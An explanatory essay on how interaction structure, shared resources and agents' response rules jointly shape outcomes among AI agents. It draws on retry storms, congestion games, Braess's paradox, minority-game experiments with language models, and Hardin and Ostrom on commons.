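# How interaction structure and shared resources shape outcomes among AI agents

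## What structure, objective and outcome mean here

A multi-agent system is a group of agents acting in the same environment, where one agent's actions can affect the others. An agent is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Today it is usually a large language model with instructions and some tools, such as a code editor. Developers run groups of agents to write software, trade and negotiate. A group's results depend partly on the agents and partly on how they are arranged: who sees whom, who acts when, what resources they share, and how their separate answers are combined into one decision. Researchers disagree about how much the agents and the arrangement each contribute, and much of the disagreement arises because they use the same words to mean different things.

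### A crowd of identical agents

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of engineers who, on 15 April 2026, set eleven copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write scripts for a list of security findings. All eleven sent their requests through one account on a service with a rate limit, a cap on requests per minute. Two agents lost their connections and a third received a gateway error. Each of the three had used about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill a model's work) and lost all of that work. The other eight finished. According to the team, the service had enough capacity for all eleven in sequence, and a gap of five seconds between agents would have prevented all three failures.

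That last claim is about a run that did not take place, but the team's simulations are consistent with it. When five simulated agents shared a service limited to 50 requests a minute, all of them finished, but all of them failed when the number rose to ten. The simulation is harsher than real conditions because a simulated agent gives up at its first unrecoverable error. Its replay of the April incident lost 73 percent of the agents, compared with 27 percent in the real incident.

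Retrying after a refusal can make things worse. Suppose that ten identical agents share such a service and all send a request at the same moment. The service accepts a few and refuses the rest. Because the refused agents run the same code, they wait equally long, retry together and meet another round of refusals. Engineers call this a thundering herd. *ContinuityBench* (2026) reports one that locked a test system out of its backup provider, and illustrates the mechanism with 100 clients on a service that allows 15 requests a minute. Clients that all waited exactly 2.0 seconds before retrying kept the limit exhausted. Adding a random amount to each wait, known as jitter, spread the retries out and let the limit reset.

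Nobody gave these agents a bad goal, and each did something reasonable with the refusal in front of it.

### Objective, response rule and outcome

An agent's objective is what someone has instructed or trained it to achieve. Its response rule is the probability of each action given what the agent observes. The response rule can easily change while the objective stays the same. Jitter, for example, ends the storm by changing only what each client does after a refusal, and every client still aims to get its request through. Habits that nobody asked for, such as siding with a majority, are also part of the response rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, uses the term "specification-execution gap" for a related problem, in which an agent can do things at run time that the person it acts for never specified and may not know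 about.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into a formal model. Each agent i has an objective, given by a utility function u_i that assigns a number to every combination of state and joint action. It also has a response rule, given by a policy π_i that turns the agent's history of observations, messages and actions into probabilities over its next action. The rest of the model describes the surroundings: the set of agents, the possible states and actions, what each agent observes, a transition function T that gives the probability of the next state, and a communication function C, where C(i, j, t) = 1 if agent i may send a message to agent j at time t.

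With these pieces one can write down how likely any course of events is. If the agents choose simultaneously, each from its own history, and messages count as actions, then a run through states s_0, s_1, … with joint actions a_0, a_1, … has the probability

P(run) = P(s_0) × ∏_t [ T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) × ∏_i π_i(a_{i,t} | h_{i,t}) ]

where h_{i,t} is agent i's history up to time t. The utilities appear nowhere in the formula. Objectives affect the course of events only by way of the response rules. This is awkward for experimenters. A researcher who rewrites the agents' goals and gets the same collective result may have found a powerful structure, or may simply have failed to move the response rules.

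The outcome is the state of the whole group by some stated measure, such as the number of tasks finished. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that good behaviour by the components does not guarantee a good effect at the system level, so analysts have to judge the effect there. It also defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce from the behaviour of the single components. Taken literally, this definition rules out prediction. The formula suggests a milder reading, in which response rules alone do not give the outcome but response rules and structure together do, at least in principle. In practice, the transition function may be unknown, and nobody may have measured how the agents respond in the unusual situations a group creates. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) says more carefully that observers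 cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual agents alone.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that one agent's action places on others and that the agent does not count. Retries are an example. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls them "selfish" because a client that retries uses more of the server's time to raise its own chance of success. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can do better by its own objective by changing only its own action. The retry storm is not an equilibrium. If a few places open up in each round, a client that came back a tenth of a second before the crowd would get one of them. The storm lasts because the clients' code does not search for such gains, so an analysis that started from the clients' objectives and looked for equilibria would miss it.

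### The parts of structure

Interaction structure is everything that links agents and is not inside any of them. It has six main parts.

- The interaction network records who acts on, or trades with, whom. Its shape can multiply small habits. The Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of a call that passes through five layers of services, with three tries at each layer. When the database at the bottom starts to fail, its load can rise by a factor of 3^5 = 243.
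- The observation network records who can see whose actions or messages. Among the ten retrying agents it is empty, since each sees only its own refusals. Where it is dense, a cascade becomes possible, in which agents act because others did, whatever their own information says. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* considers a prediction market whose AI traders herd toward early signals, and suggests that the operator could delay the release of aggregate positions. That changes what the traders see and leaves the traders alone.
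- The schedule sets the order and timing of actions. The five-second gap between coding agents is purely a change of schedule.
- The aggregation rule turns several outputs into one result, as a majority vote does. Agents with separate tasks, like the eleven coders, have none.
- The shared resource is whatever the agents draw on in common. A shared capacity can serve only so many users at once and recovers when they leave; a rate-limited service is one. A shared stock shrinks with use and regrows, if at all, from what is left. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies a reserve of this sort, where a withdrawal meets one agent's current demand while similar withdrawals by several agents run the reserve down and reduce later service for the group.
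- Group size counts as structure too. *WolfSociety* (2026), a simulation study of financial agents, varied the number of agents and the fraction of harmful ones while roles, rules and harmful strategies stayed fixed. Larger societies collapsed at a smaller harmful fraction, although the number of harmful agents needed was larger.

These parts are hard to vary one at a time. Agyemang and colleagues kept the limit at 50 requests a minute while they went from 5 simulated agents to 50, so size and scarcity rose together and their effects cannot be separated. Outcomes also depend on how a service handles excess demand. When the team ran ten agents against each of two local model servers, which queue requests internally, all ten finished without coordination.

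### Payoffs, and the difference between a game form and a game

Payoffs are hard to classify because a fee or a score seems to belong to the environment, but it influences an agent only if the agent's objective gives it some weight. Game theory can separate the environment from the objective by using a game form, which *Power in Game Forms* (Miller, 2007) defines as a game without any information about the players' preferences, payoffs or utilities. A game form is a function from combinations of actions to outcomes. Voting procedures and constitutions are examples. Adding each player's ranking of the outcomes turns a game form into a game.

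In this example, a busy service has just rejected requests from two agents, A and B. Each agent can either wait or retry immediately. Each entry gives the number of minutes A needs to finish, followed by the number B needs. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B waits | B retries at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 6, 1 |
| A retries at once | 1, 6 | 5, 5 |

This table is a game form because it contains times but no preferences. Suppose that each agent's objective is to finish its own task early. If B waits, A needs 1 minute by retrying and 3 by waiting; if B retries, A needs 5 by retrying and 6 by waiting. So A retries in either case. B does the same, and both take 5 minutes when they could have taken 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individually best choices leave everybody worse off. Now suppose that each agent's objective is to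 keep the total time low. If B waits, the total is 6 minutes if A waits and 7 if A retries; if B retries, the total is 7 if A waits and 10 if A retries. So A waits in either case, B does too, and both finish in 3 minutes under the same rules. But if the developer gives the agents this second objective and leaves in place code that always retries at once, they still take 5 minutes, because their response rule does not depend on the objective.

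Whether the incentives changed between the first case and the second depends on whether "incentives" means the table or the ranking, and published work uses the word both ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' "incentives", using the word for their objectives. Huang and colleagues list "incentive parameters" among the interaction-level variables that they change while keeping objectives fixed. In one of their experiments, agents compete for cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee a place in the queue, and the researchers vary the fee. The size of the fee is part of the game form, but it can deter only agents whose objectives count money.

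Classifying payoffs carelessly can decide in advance whether an outcome is attributed to the structure or to the agents. If payoffs count entirely as structure, "structure decides" becomes nearly true by definition, because the structure then includes the agents' objectives. Every dilemma becomes a defect of the agents if payoffs are instead assigned entirely to them. The question stays open if the schedule of fees and points counts as structure and the weight an agent gives them counts as part of its objective. Even this division is less clear for language models, because a prompt stating that each sale earns ten points describes a rule and can also work as an instruction to collect points.

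### Three theses

The claim that structure matters can mean at least three things, and different observations would count against each.

The fixing thesis is that structure determines the outcome, so different agents placed in the same arrangement produce the same collective result. It covers arguments about robust agent-agnostic processes, which supposedly run to the same end whatever the agents in them want. "Outcome" has to mean the distribution of group results over many runs, because chance plays a part even among identical agents. In April, for example, eight of the eleven coders happened to space their requests well enough and three did not. The thesis is refuted for a given structure if two populations of agents, run repeatedly under the same rules, get results that differ by more than chance. It is trivially true of a few structures, such as a service that is switched off and therefore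 refuses every agent.

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) comes close to the fixing thesis. In the networks it describes, a hierarchy formed although no agent had been aligned toward dominance, and it concludes that the dynamics "belong to the interaction rather than to any agent within it". But its explanation of the hierarchy includes imitation, a response rule the agents use to reduce their prediction errors. The finding is evidence against an objective of dominance as the cause, but it doesn't show whether agents that imitate less would have formed a hierarchy.

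The limiting thesis makes a weaker claim, that structure restricts which outcomes are possible and the agents determine which of those occurs. In the table above, no pair of objectives gets both agents finished in 1 minute, because no cell contains that result. Miller uses this idea to measure power by the outcomes that a player or coalition can preclude, which can be listed without knowing anyone's preferences. By waiting, A can preclude the outcome in which both take 5 minutes, but it cannot guarantee the one in which both take 3. Miller also gives a result that counts against the fixing thesis for collective decisions. Unless one player is a dictator, no distribution of power can guarantee that there is exactly one outcome that no coalition has both the power and the wish to upset. With a dictator, the outcome depends on the dictator's preferences. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely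 to be Cooperative* (2026) also points out that several outcomes may be equilibria, with no guarantee that separate choices lead to a good one. The limiting thesis fails if an outcome occurs that the structure was supposed to exclude. Because every structure excludes something, the thesis is trivially true unless its defender names the excluded outcomes beforehand.

According to the joint thesis, structure and agents act together in such a way that neither has a separate share. Add to the example a gate that forces refused agents into a queue, so that both finish in 3 minutes whatever their objectives. The gate saves two minutes for each agent with a selfish objective and nothing for agents that minimise the total. How large, then, is the effect of the gate? There is no answer until someone says which agents are behind it. The proper test is a crossed experiment, in which researchers run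 every type of agent in every structure. Write the outcome for structure s and agent type a as

Y(s, a) = m + S(s) + A(a) + J(s, a)

where m is the overall mean, S and A are the separate contributions, and J is whatever those two leave unexplained. If J is zero within the margin of error, the joint thesis is false for those agents and structures, and it makes sense to speak of shares. The fixing thesis requires more, namely that A and J are both zero. One complication is the scale. Two influences that multiply each other leave a J in minutes and none in logarithms of minutes, so experimenters have to choose the measure before they look at the results.

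Most existing evidence falls short of this design. Huang and colleagues change only the interaction and hold roles, prompts and objectives constant, which can show that structure matters but not how much it matters compared with the agents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses several other studies to argue that aligned agents can produce misaligned collectives, but concedes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Those studies therefore don't rule out the possibility that better agents would have avoided the bad result.

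### How Hammond and colleagues sort failures

In their taxonomy for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping or opposed. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to cooperate and at least one could have done better without leaving any other worse off. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, where the spread of pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent in non-monopoly markets.

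In addition to these failure modes, the paper lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. It describes them as "largely independent of the agents' precise incentives". A footnote adds that in some failures the agents' incompetence or vulnerability is critical and their objectives matter less.

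This arrangement makes sense only if both structure and objectives affect outcomes. If the fixing thesis were true in general, sorting by objectives would pick out nothing that affects results, and if objectives were enough, a list of factors that operate across different objectives would have little use. Single entries can also combine the two. The taxonomy defines network effects as dramatic changes in a group that follow from minor changes in the agents' properties or in their pattern of connections. The paper also reports an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which three populations, each made up of copies of one model, played the same repeated social dilemma. Cooperation stayed around 80 to 90 percent among copies of Claude, began near 70 percent and fell among copies of GPT-4, and was often below 60 percent among copies of Gemini. Still, the taxonomy was built to organise risks,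 and its assumption that both structure and objectives matter is not evidence that they do.

Response rules have no clear place in the sorting by objectives. In one of the paper's own experiments, one model was trained on American driving conventions, under which drivers yield to an emergency vehicle by moving right, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers move left. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained base models. Both models had the objective of clearing the road and neither convention is faulty, but the two response rules were incompatible on one road.

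The retry storm is even harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues count objectives as identical only if the agents have the same preferences over outcomes, so ten agents that each pursue their own task have symmetric objectives, and their storm is a conflict. If the user had told each agent to get all ten tasks done, the same storm would be a miscoordination. With the same retry code, the requests would arrive at the same times in both cases, and a queue or jitter would help equally.

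## Crowding: many agents using one limited service

The retry storm was a failure of timing among agents whose code gave them no choices. But users of a busy service can usually choose to go elsewhere, come back later or do without. Such a service is a shared capacity, so crowding does it no lasting damage. Most of the theory is about drivers and roads, but it applies to any users who share something that gets worse as more of them use it.

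### Congestion games

A congestion game has a set of players, a set of resources, and for each resource a cost that depends only on how many players use it. Each player picks a resource, or a combination such as the roads that make up a route, and the player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources picked. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that they always have an equilibrium in which no player chooses at random. Many other games have no such equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so one player always has a reason to change.

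Rosenthal's proof uses a single number, the potential. In the notation of *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020), n_e players use resource e, each pays f_e(n_e), and the potential is

φ = Σ_e [ f_e(1) + f_e(2) + … + f_e(n_e) ]

The potential adds up the cost each player would face on arrival if players joined each resource one at a time, so it is not the total cost. When a player moves from resource a to resource b, they no longer face f_a(n_a), the last term in the sum for a, and instead face f_b(n_b + 1), the new last term in the sum for b. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the player's own cost. As *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) explains, every move that helps the mover also lowers the potential, and the potential cannot fall forever. When no such moves remain, no player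 can gain by moving alone.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a simple congestion game with 50 drivers and two identical roads. A road with n drivers takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes. If 47 drivers are on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, but a driver who switches to the other road needs only 26.4. If drivers switch one at a time, they will keep switching until each road has 25 drivers and everyone needs 60 minutes.

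But the proof assumes that they move one at a time. If all 47 move together, the other road is crowded the next day. This is roughly what happened when Ezaki and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose roads simultaneously each morning, knowing only their own recent trips. Almost every agent changed roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. An equilibrium existed, and each agent aimed for a short trip, but the way they responded to their recent trips made them overshoot the equilibrium every morning.

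### The price of anarchy

Users who reach an equilibrium may still be worse off than they need to be. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. A very large number of drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes one hour, and a narrow road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. Since the narrow road never takes more than an hour, drivers who want a short trip all take it, and the average trip takes one hour. If the drivers split evenly, the narrow road would take half an hour and the wide road an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. This is the best possible average, because the average is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is smallest at x = 1/2. No driver would have a longer trip than at the equilibrium. But the even split is unstable, because any driver on the wide road could save about half an hour by switching.

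The price of anarchy is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total delay. In Pigou's example it is 4/3. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that it is at most 4/3 in a network of any size or shape, if the delay on each link rises linearly with traffic and each user is a negligible share of the traffic.

The linearity matters. Suppose the narrow road takes x^10 hours, so it barely slows down until it is nearly full. Selfish drivers still all take it and average one hour. The best arrangement sends about 79 percent of them down the narrow road and averages 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5, and higher powers raise it without limit. A rate-limited service resembles this case more than Pigou's, because it works normally up to its limit and then rejects further requests. For general delay functions, Roughgarden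 and Tardos proved a weaker guarantee, that the total delay under selfish routing is at most the total delay of twice as much traffic under the best routing.

An older result connects the inefficiency to users' objectives. When x users share a link with delay ℓ(x), one more user experiences ℓ(x) and adds x·ℓ′(x) to the total delay of the others, which is the externality. If every user counted both terms, the resulting equilibrium would minimize total delay, provided that total delay on each link is a convex function of traffic. On Pigou's narrow road, the two terms add up to 2x, which equals the wide road's 1 when x = 1/2, so these drivers would divide evenly between the roads without anybody directing them.

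### Braess's paradox

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that an extra road can make every driver slower. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) presents a version in which 4,000 drivers travel from A to B through either C or D. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on the route through C and last on the route through D. At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

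Suppose a new link opens from C to D and takes no time to drive. A driver can use it to take both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. A narrow stretch takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, and a wide one takes 45, so each driver prefers the link whatever the others do. Everyone then needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85, as HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from a mathematics laboratory in Heidelberg, shows. According to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), researchers have observed the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

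The result changes if each driver instead tries to keep the total delay of all 4,000 low. If y drivers use the link and the rest divide evenly, each narrow stretch carries 2,000 + y/2 drivers, and the total delay in minutes is

T(y) = 2 × (2,000 + y/2)² / 100 + 45 × (4,000 − y)

This is smallest at y = 500. The 500 drivers on the link need 45 minutes, the other 3,500 need 67.5, and the average is about 64.7.

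| Average delay in minutes | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver minimises own delay | 65 | 80 |
| Each driver minimises total delay | 65 | 64.7 |

So the harm needs both the link and drivers who care only about their own trips. The drivers' objective makes no difference without the link, and the link helps slightly when drivers minimise the total. The fixing thesis is false for the network with the link, because two populations get different results under the same rules. The joint thesis describes the table well.

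The second row is also fragile. After the link opens, 3,500 drivers take 2.5 minutes longer than before, and any one of them could save 22.5 minutes by using the link. If those drivers were AI agents working for separate customers, each customer would have good reason to want a more selfish agent.

### El Farol and the minority game

Drivers in these examples can work out which route is faster, but users must often decide before they know how many others will turn up. W. Brian Arthur's El Farol problem (1994) describes this situation. Each week N people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if at most C of them come, and they know only past attendance. No forecasting rule can be right if everybody uses it, because everyone goes when it predicts a quiet night and stays at home when it predicts a crowd.

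Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the puzzle into the minority game in 1997. Each player picks one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Mori and Johnson (2026) summarise the later research in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, writing that simple adaptive players can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies differ. Differences between the players matter more than how clever each one is.

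A formula in the same paper shows how much similarity costs. If each of N agents goes with probability p and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, attendance A has the variance

Var(A) = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With 100 agents, 50 places and p = 1/2, attendance has a standard deviation of 5 if the agents choose independently. A correlation of only 0.1 between their choices raises it to 16.5, and attendance of 65 or more is no longer rare. Reading the same history in the same way is enough to correlate the agents' choices, even if they never copy or see one another.

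### Johnson's scarcity experiment

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested how learning, group formation, scarcity and differences between agents combine in a game of this kind. Seven agents ran six language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. The models had between 124 and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. In each round, every agent either requests a resource or holds back. The resource can serve C agents, where C ranges from 1 to 6. If C or fewer agents request it, they each score +1 and the others score −1. If more than C request it, the system is overloaded and the scores are reversed. The main measure is the share of rounds with an overload.

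The agents know neither C nor the size of the population, and they don't reason about the game. Each model receives the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and produces probabilities for the next digit. Outside code, which does know C, adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum q is the model's implied chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, and the chance that it makes a request is

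P(request) = d·q + (1 − d)(1 − q)

An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with d = 0 does the opposite. If q is 0.8, the first makes a request with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

Johnson compared five populations at each capacity. Learning means agents adjust their dispositions in small random steps. Grouping means they also sense the others, join those with similar dispositions, and leave a group when their loyalty falls too low.

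| Population | Overload when C is under half of N | Overload when C is over about 0.6 of N |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, no learning | Lowest | Above the two mixed learning populations |
| Identical, learning | Highest | Above the two mixed learning populations |
| Mixed models, no learning | Middling | Above the two mixed learning populations |
| Mixed models, learning | Above the grouping population | Near zero |
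| Mixed models, learning, grouping | Below the same population without grouping | Near zero, but generally slightly higher than without grouping |

More sophisticated populations therefore did worse than the simplest one when places were scarce and better when places were plentiful. The effect reversed when capacity was about half the population, and Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity-to-population ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

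The group sizes explain the reversal. The seven agents usually sorted themselves into two opposed groups of three and one loner. A group of three that acts together overloads a resource with two places but fits easily into one with four. Grouping still helps under scarcity because identical learning agents can otherwise form a herd of seven. The variance of demand grows with the squares of the group sizes, so a herd contributes up to 7² = 49, compared with 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the usual groups.

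However, Johnson calculated the results for the winning simple population instead of running it. Each of its agents requests the resource at random with probability C/N, the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, which the other agents are not given. By the binomial formula, seven such agents overload the resource in 26 to 36 percent of rounds at every capacity from 1 to 6. The simple agents' advantage under scarcity therefore comes partly from being given the ratio. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap software on the cars, but this software would have to be set with the ratio of two stations to seven cars.

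Johnson also reports that some individuals benefit when the population as a whole fails. With one place for seven agents, the grouped population overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, while its followers won 84.2 percent of the time. The followers earned most of these wins by holding back, so they got almost no use of the resource. A request can win only in the 8.5 percent of rounds without an overload, which means the followers won by holding back in at least three-quarters of all rounds.

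All five populations face the same scoring rule. They differ in their response rules and, in the last population, in what the agents can sense about one another. The experiment is good evidence that such differences can change a group's result even when the scoring rule stays the same, and that the direction of the change depends on capacity. It is weaker evidence about each feature separately, because Johnson studied only five of the eight possible combinations of diversity, learning and grouping, and grouping never appears without the other two. Johnson also added the grouping mechanism in code, so the results don't show that agents would form such groups by themselves.

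Johnson defends the small scale as realistic for groups of about 3 to 15 devices that run a small model locally. That may be fair for chargers and infusion pumps, but the results don't show how thousands of agents, or agents that can think about the game, would behave.

### Larger models and larger groups

To check the effect of model size, Johnson cites experiments by Mori and Johnson in which three or four commercial models played a similar game. These agents knew how many agents and places there were. With four agents and two places, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the resource would have been overloaded in 31.25 percent of rounds.

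This is weaker evidence against capable models than it looks. Mori and Johnson warn that personality prompts and methods of randomising also varied between the runs. The benchmark is also a problem, because the agents were told to maximise their scores. Under this scoring rule, four identical, independent players are in equilibrium when each goes with probability 0.65, which produces an overload 57 percent of the time. The smaller models were close to that figure, so much of the gap between them and the coins may come from the scoring rule rather than from any failure of the models. Another figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with the result for large models. It places 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs in a cluster whose members, on average, took part in an overload in 20.6 percent of rounds. If these are the same runs, the average should be at least 54 percent, because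 an overload takes at least three of the four agents.

The runs in which all agents had the same personality are more informative. Three large-model agents, with identical personality sentences added to their prompts, competed for one place. Cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25 percent of rounds, agents that expected past patterns to continue in 81 percent, and optimists in 89 percent. The cautious prompt mentions a dislike of crowds, so it may have changed the agents' objective as well as their expectations. The optimists' prompt concerns only their expectations.

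Ezaki and colleagues got a similar swing in their road game, with 50 agents, by changing one sentence in a daily broadcast. When the broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When it also warned that many drivers were likely to see the same tip and switch, trips averaged 95 minutes, because about 96 percent of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently expecting the others to leave. The crowding persisted in runs that continued to round 100, although any one agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning averaged 62 minutes, and their habits varied much more than the agents' did.

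The crowding was worse with some models than with others. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about 3 minutes because of the warning, and copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash lost about 5. GPT-5.4 mini did better with reasoning switched on, at 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck even without the warning. All the prompts included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the mistake.

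A second experiment counted how many jobs finished when agents crowded onto one server. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. A had just recovered from a failure, and the agents saw a true record of one successful request there. In four of the five models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, practically every valid request went to A, so about six jobs finished and B stood idle. An agent that chose B instead would have been certain to finish, compared with a six in nine chance at A. Nine agents choosing independently with the same probabilities can finish at most 7.40 jobs on average, which happens when each picks A with probability 0.74. When there were only six jobs, copies of Claude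 Haiku 5.5 still crowded onto A, but no jobs were lost because A could take all six.

The researchers then gave every agent a random number without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other each had a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average with shared numbers and 7.25 with different ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 5.50 to 7.25, while the overall share of requests to A hardly changed in either model. Different numbers work like jitter here, because they give otherwise identical agents a way to make different choices. They had no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5, which chose A every time regardless of its number.

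## Depletion: many agents drawing on one stock

Overusing a shared stock, such as a fishery, pasture or forest, reduces what it can supply later. If a fleet catches too many fish this year, fewer remain to breed, and next year's safe catch is smaller. A server, by contrast, keeps its full capacity after being overloaded. If nine agents each send a job to a server with six places, three jobs fail, but the server can take six more as soon as it is free.

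### A lake that refills by doubling

Suppose that five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they take their catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to the limit. If the lake holds h tons and the agents take H tons between them, the next month starts with

h_next = min(100, 2 × (h − H))

If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the agents can repeat this indefinitely. If each tries to take 12, they empty the lake in the third month.

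| Month | Tons at the start | Total catch | Tons left | Tons after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (the agents want 60) | 0 | 0 |

The five agents catch 160 tons in all. If each took 10 tons a month, they would pass that total in the fourth month and still have a full lake.

Much smaller excesses also end in collapse. To sustain a steady monthly catch, the lake must start each month with twice that amount, and any shortfall doubles every month. At 51 tons a month, the lake starts 2 tons short of the 102 it needs, then 4, then 8, and by the sixth month it holds only 38 tons. By contrast, if agents send 51 requests a minute to a service with a limit of 50, it refuses one request a minute, however long they continue, provided nobody retries.

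The outcome also depends on how agents respond to a falling stock. If they take 51 percent of the stock each month instead of a fixed 51 tons, the first month is identical, but the stock shrinks by only 2 percent a month and the twelfth month starts with 80 tons. Agents that monitor the stock can also restore it. After one month at 12 tons each, the lake holds 80 tons. If the agents then cut their total catch to 30 tons for a month, the remaining 50 tons double and the lake is full again.

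### Hardin's argument

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, argued that herdsmen who share a pasture will ruin it. His essay was mainly about population growth, and the pasture was its illustration. The argument has five premises:

1. The pasture is open to all, and nothing limits how many animals a herdsman may add.
2. Each herdsman tries to maximise his own gain.
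3. The owner of an additional animal keeps all the proceeds from it, worth nearly +1.
4. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1.
5. The pasture is finite, and the herds have grown to the number it can feed.

Premises 2 to 4 imply that each herdsman does best by adding one animal after another. The pasture is already full, all the herdsmen reason this way, and nothing stops them, so the pasture fails.

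If an animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and does total damage of exactly 1, the group loses nothing. A tragedy requires total damage D that is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of herdsmen N, because the owner bears D/N and gains only if that share is below 1. With five herdsmen and D = 3, the owner gains 0.4 and the group has a net loss of 2.

Hardin's herdsman also weighs the gain and loss from each animal only once, but taking from a stock can affect later harvests. Suppose one agent takes an extra ton from the full lake, which leaves 98 tons for the next month. If the five agents then cut their total catch to 48 tons to let the lake refill, the agent that took the extra ton loses 0.4 tons and is still 0.6 ahead. If they instead hold the lake at 98 tons by taking 49 tons every month, that agent loses 0.2 tons a month and is behind from the seventh month on. So a selfish agent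 that looks far enough ahead gains from overfishing only if the others help the lake refill. We can't predict what such an agent will do from premise 2 without also specifying how the others respond.

Hardin's conclusion depends on premise 2, which is about objectives, so his argument isn't the fixing thesis, even though he described the herdsman as "locked into a system" that forces him to keep adding animals. Hardin considered changing people's objectives by appealing to conscience, but he rejected this for population growth because he thought people who respond to such appeals have fewer children, so conscience would die out over the generations. His remedies change premise 1 instead, by turning a commons into private property or by adding laws and taxes.

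### Ostrom's reply

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) objected that Hardin treated his herdsmen as trapped in a situation they could not change. Investigators deliberately keep the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma apart, but nobody does this to the users of a fishery. Ostrom argued that whether users can change their own situation is an empirical question, and that the answer varies from place to place. Her earlier survey, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002), listed the standard theory's assumptions, which need not hold in every setting: anyone may enter, users act independently without communicating, and they make no effort to change the rules.

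Her group screened more than 500 field studies and coded the few that had enough detail. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed themselves, 18 performed well. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much. All the self-organised systems had rules about who could use the resource and how to divide it, along with some monitoring and local punishment. These cases are good evidence that users can govern a commons, but researchers had to select them, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

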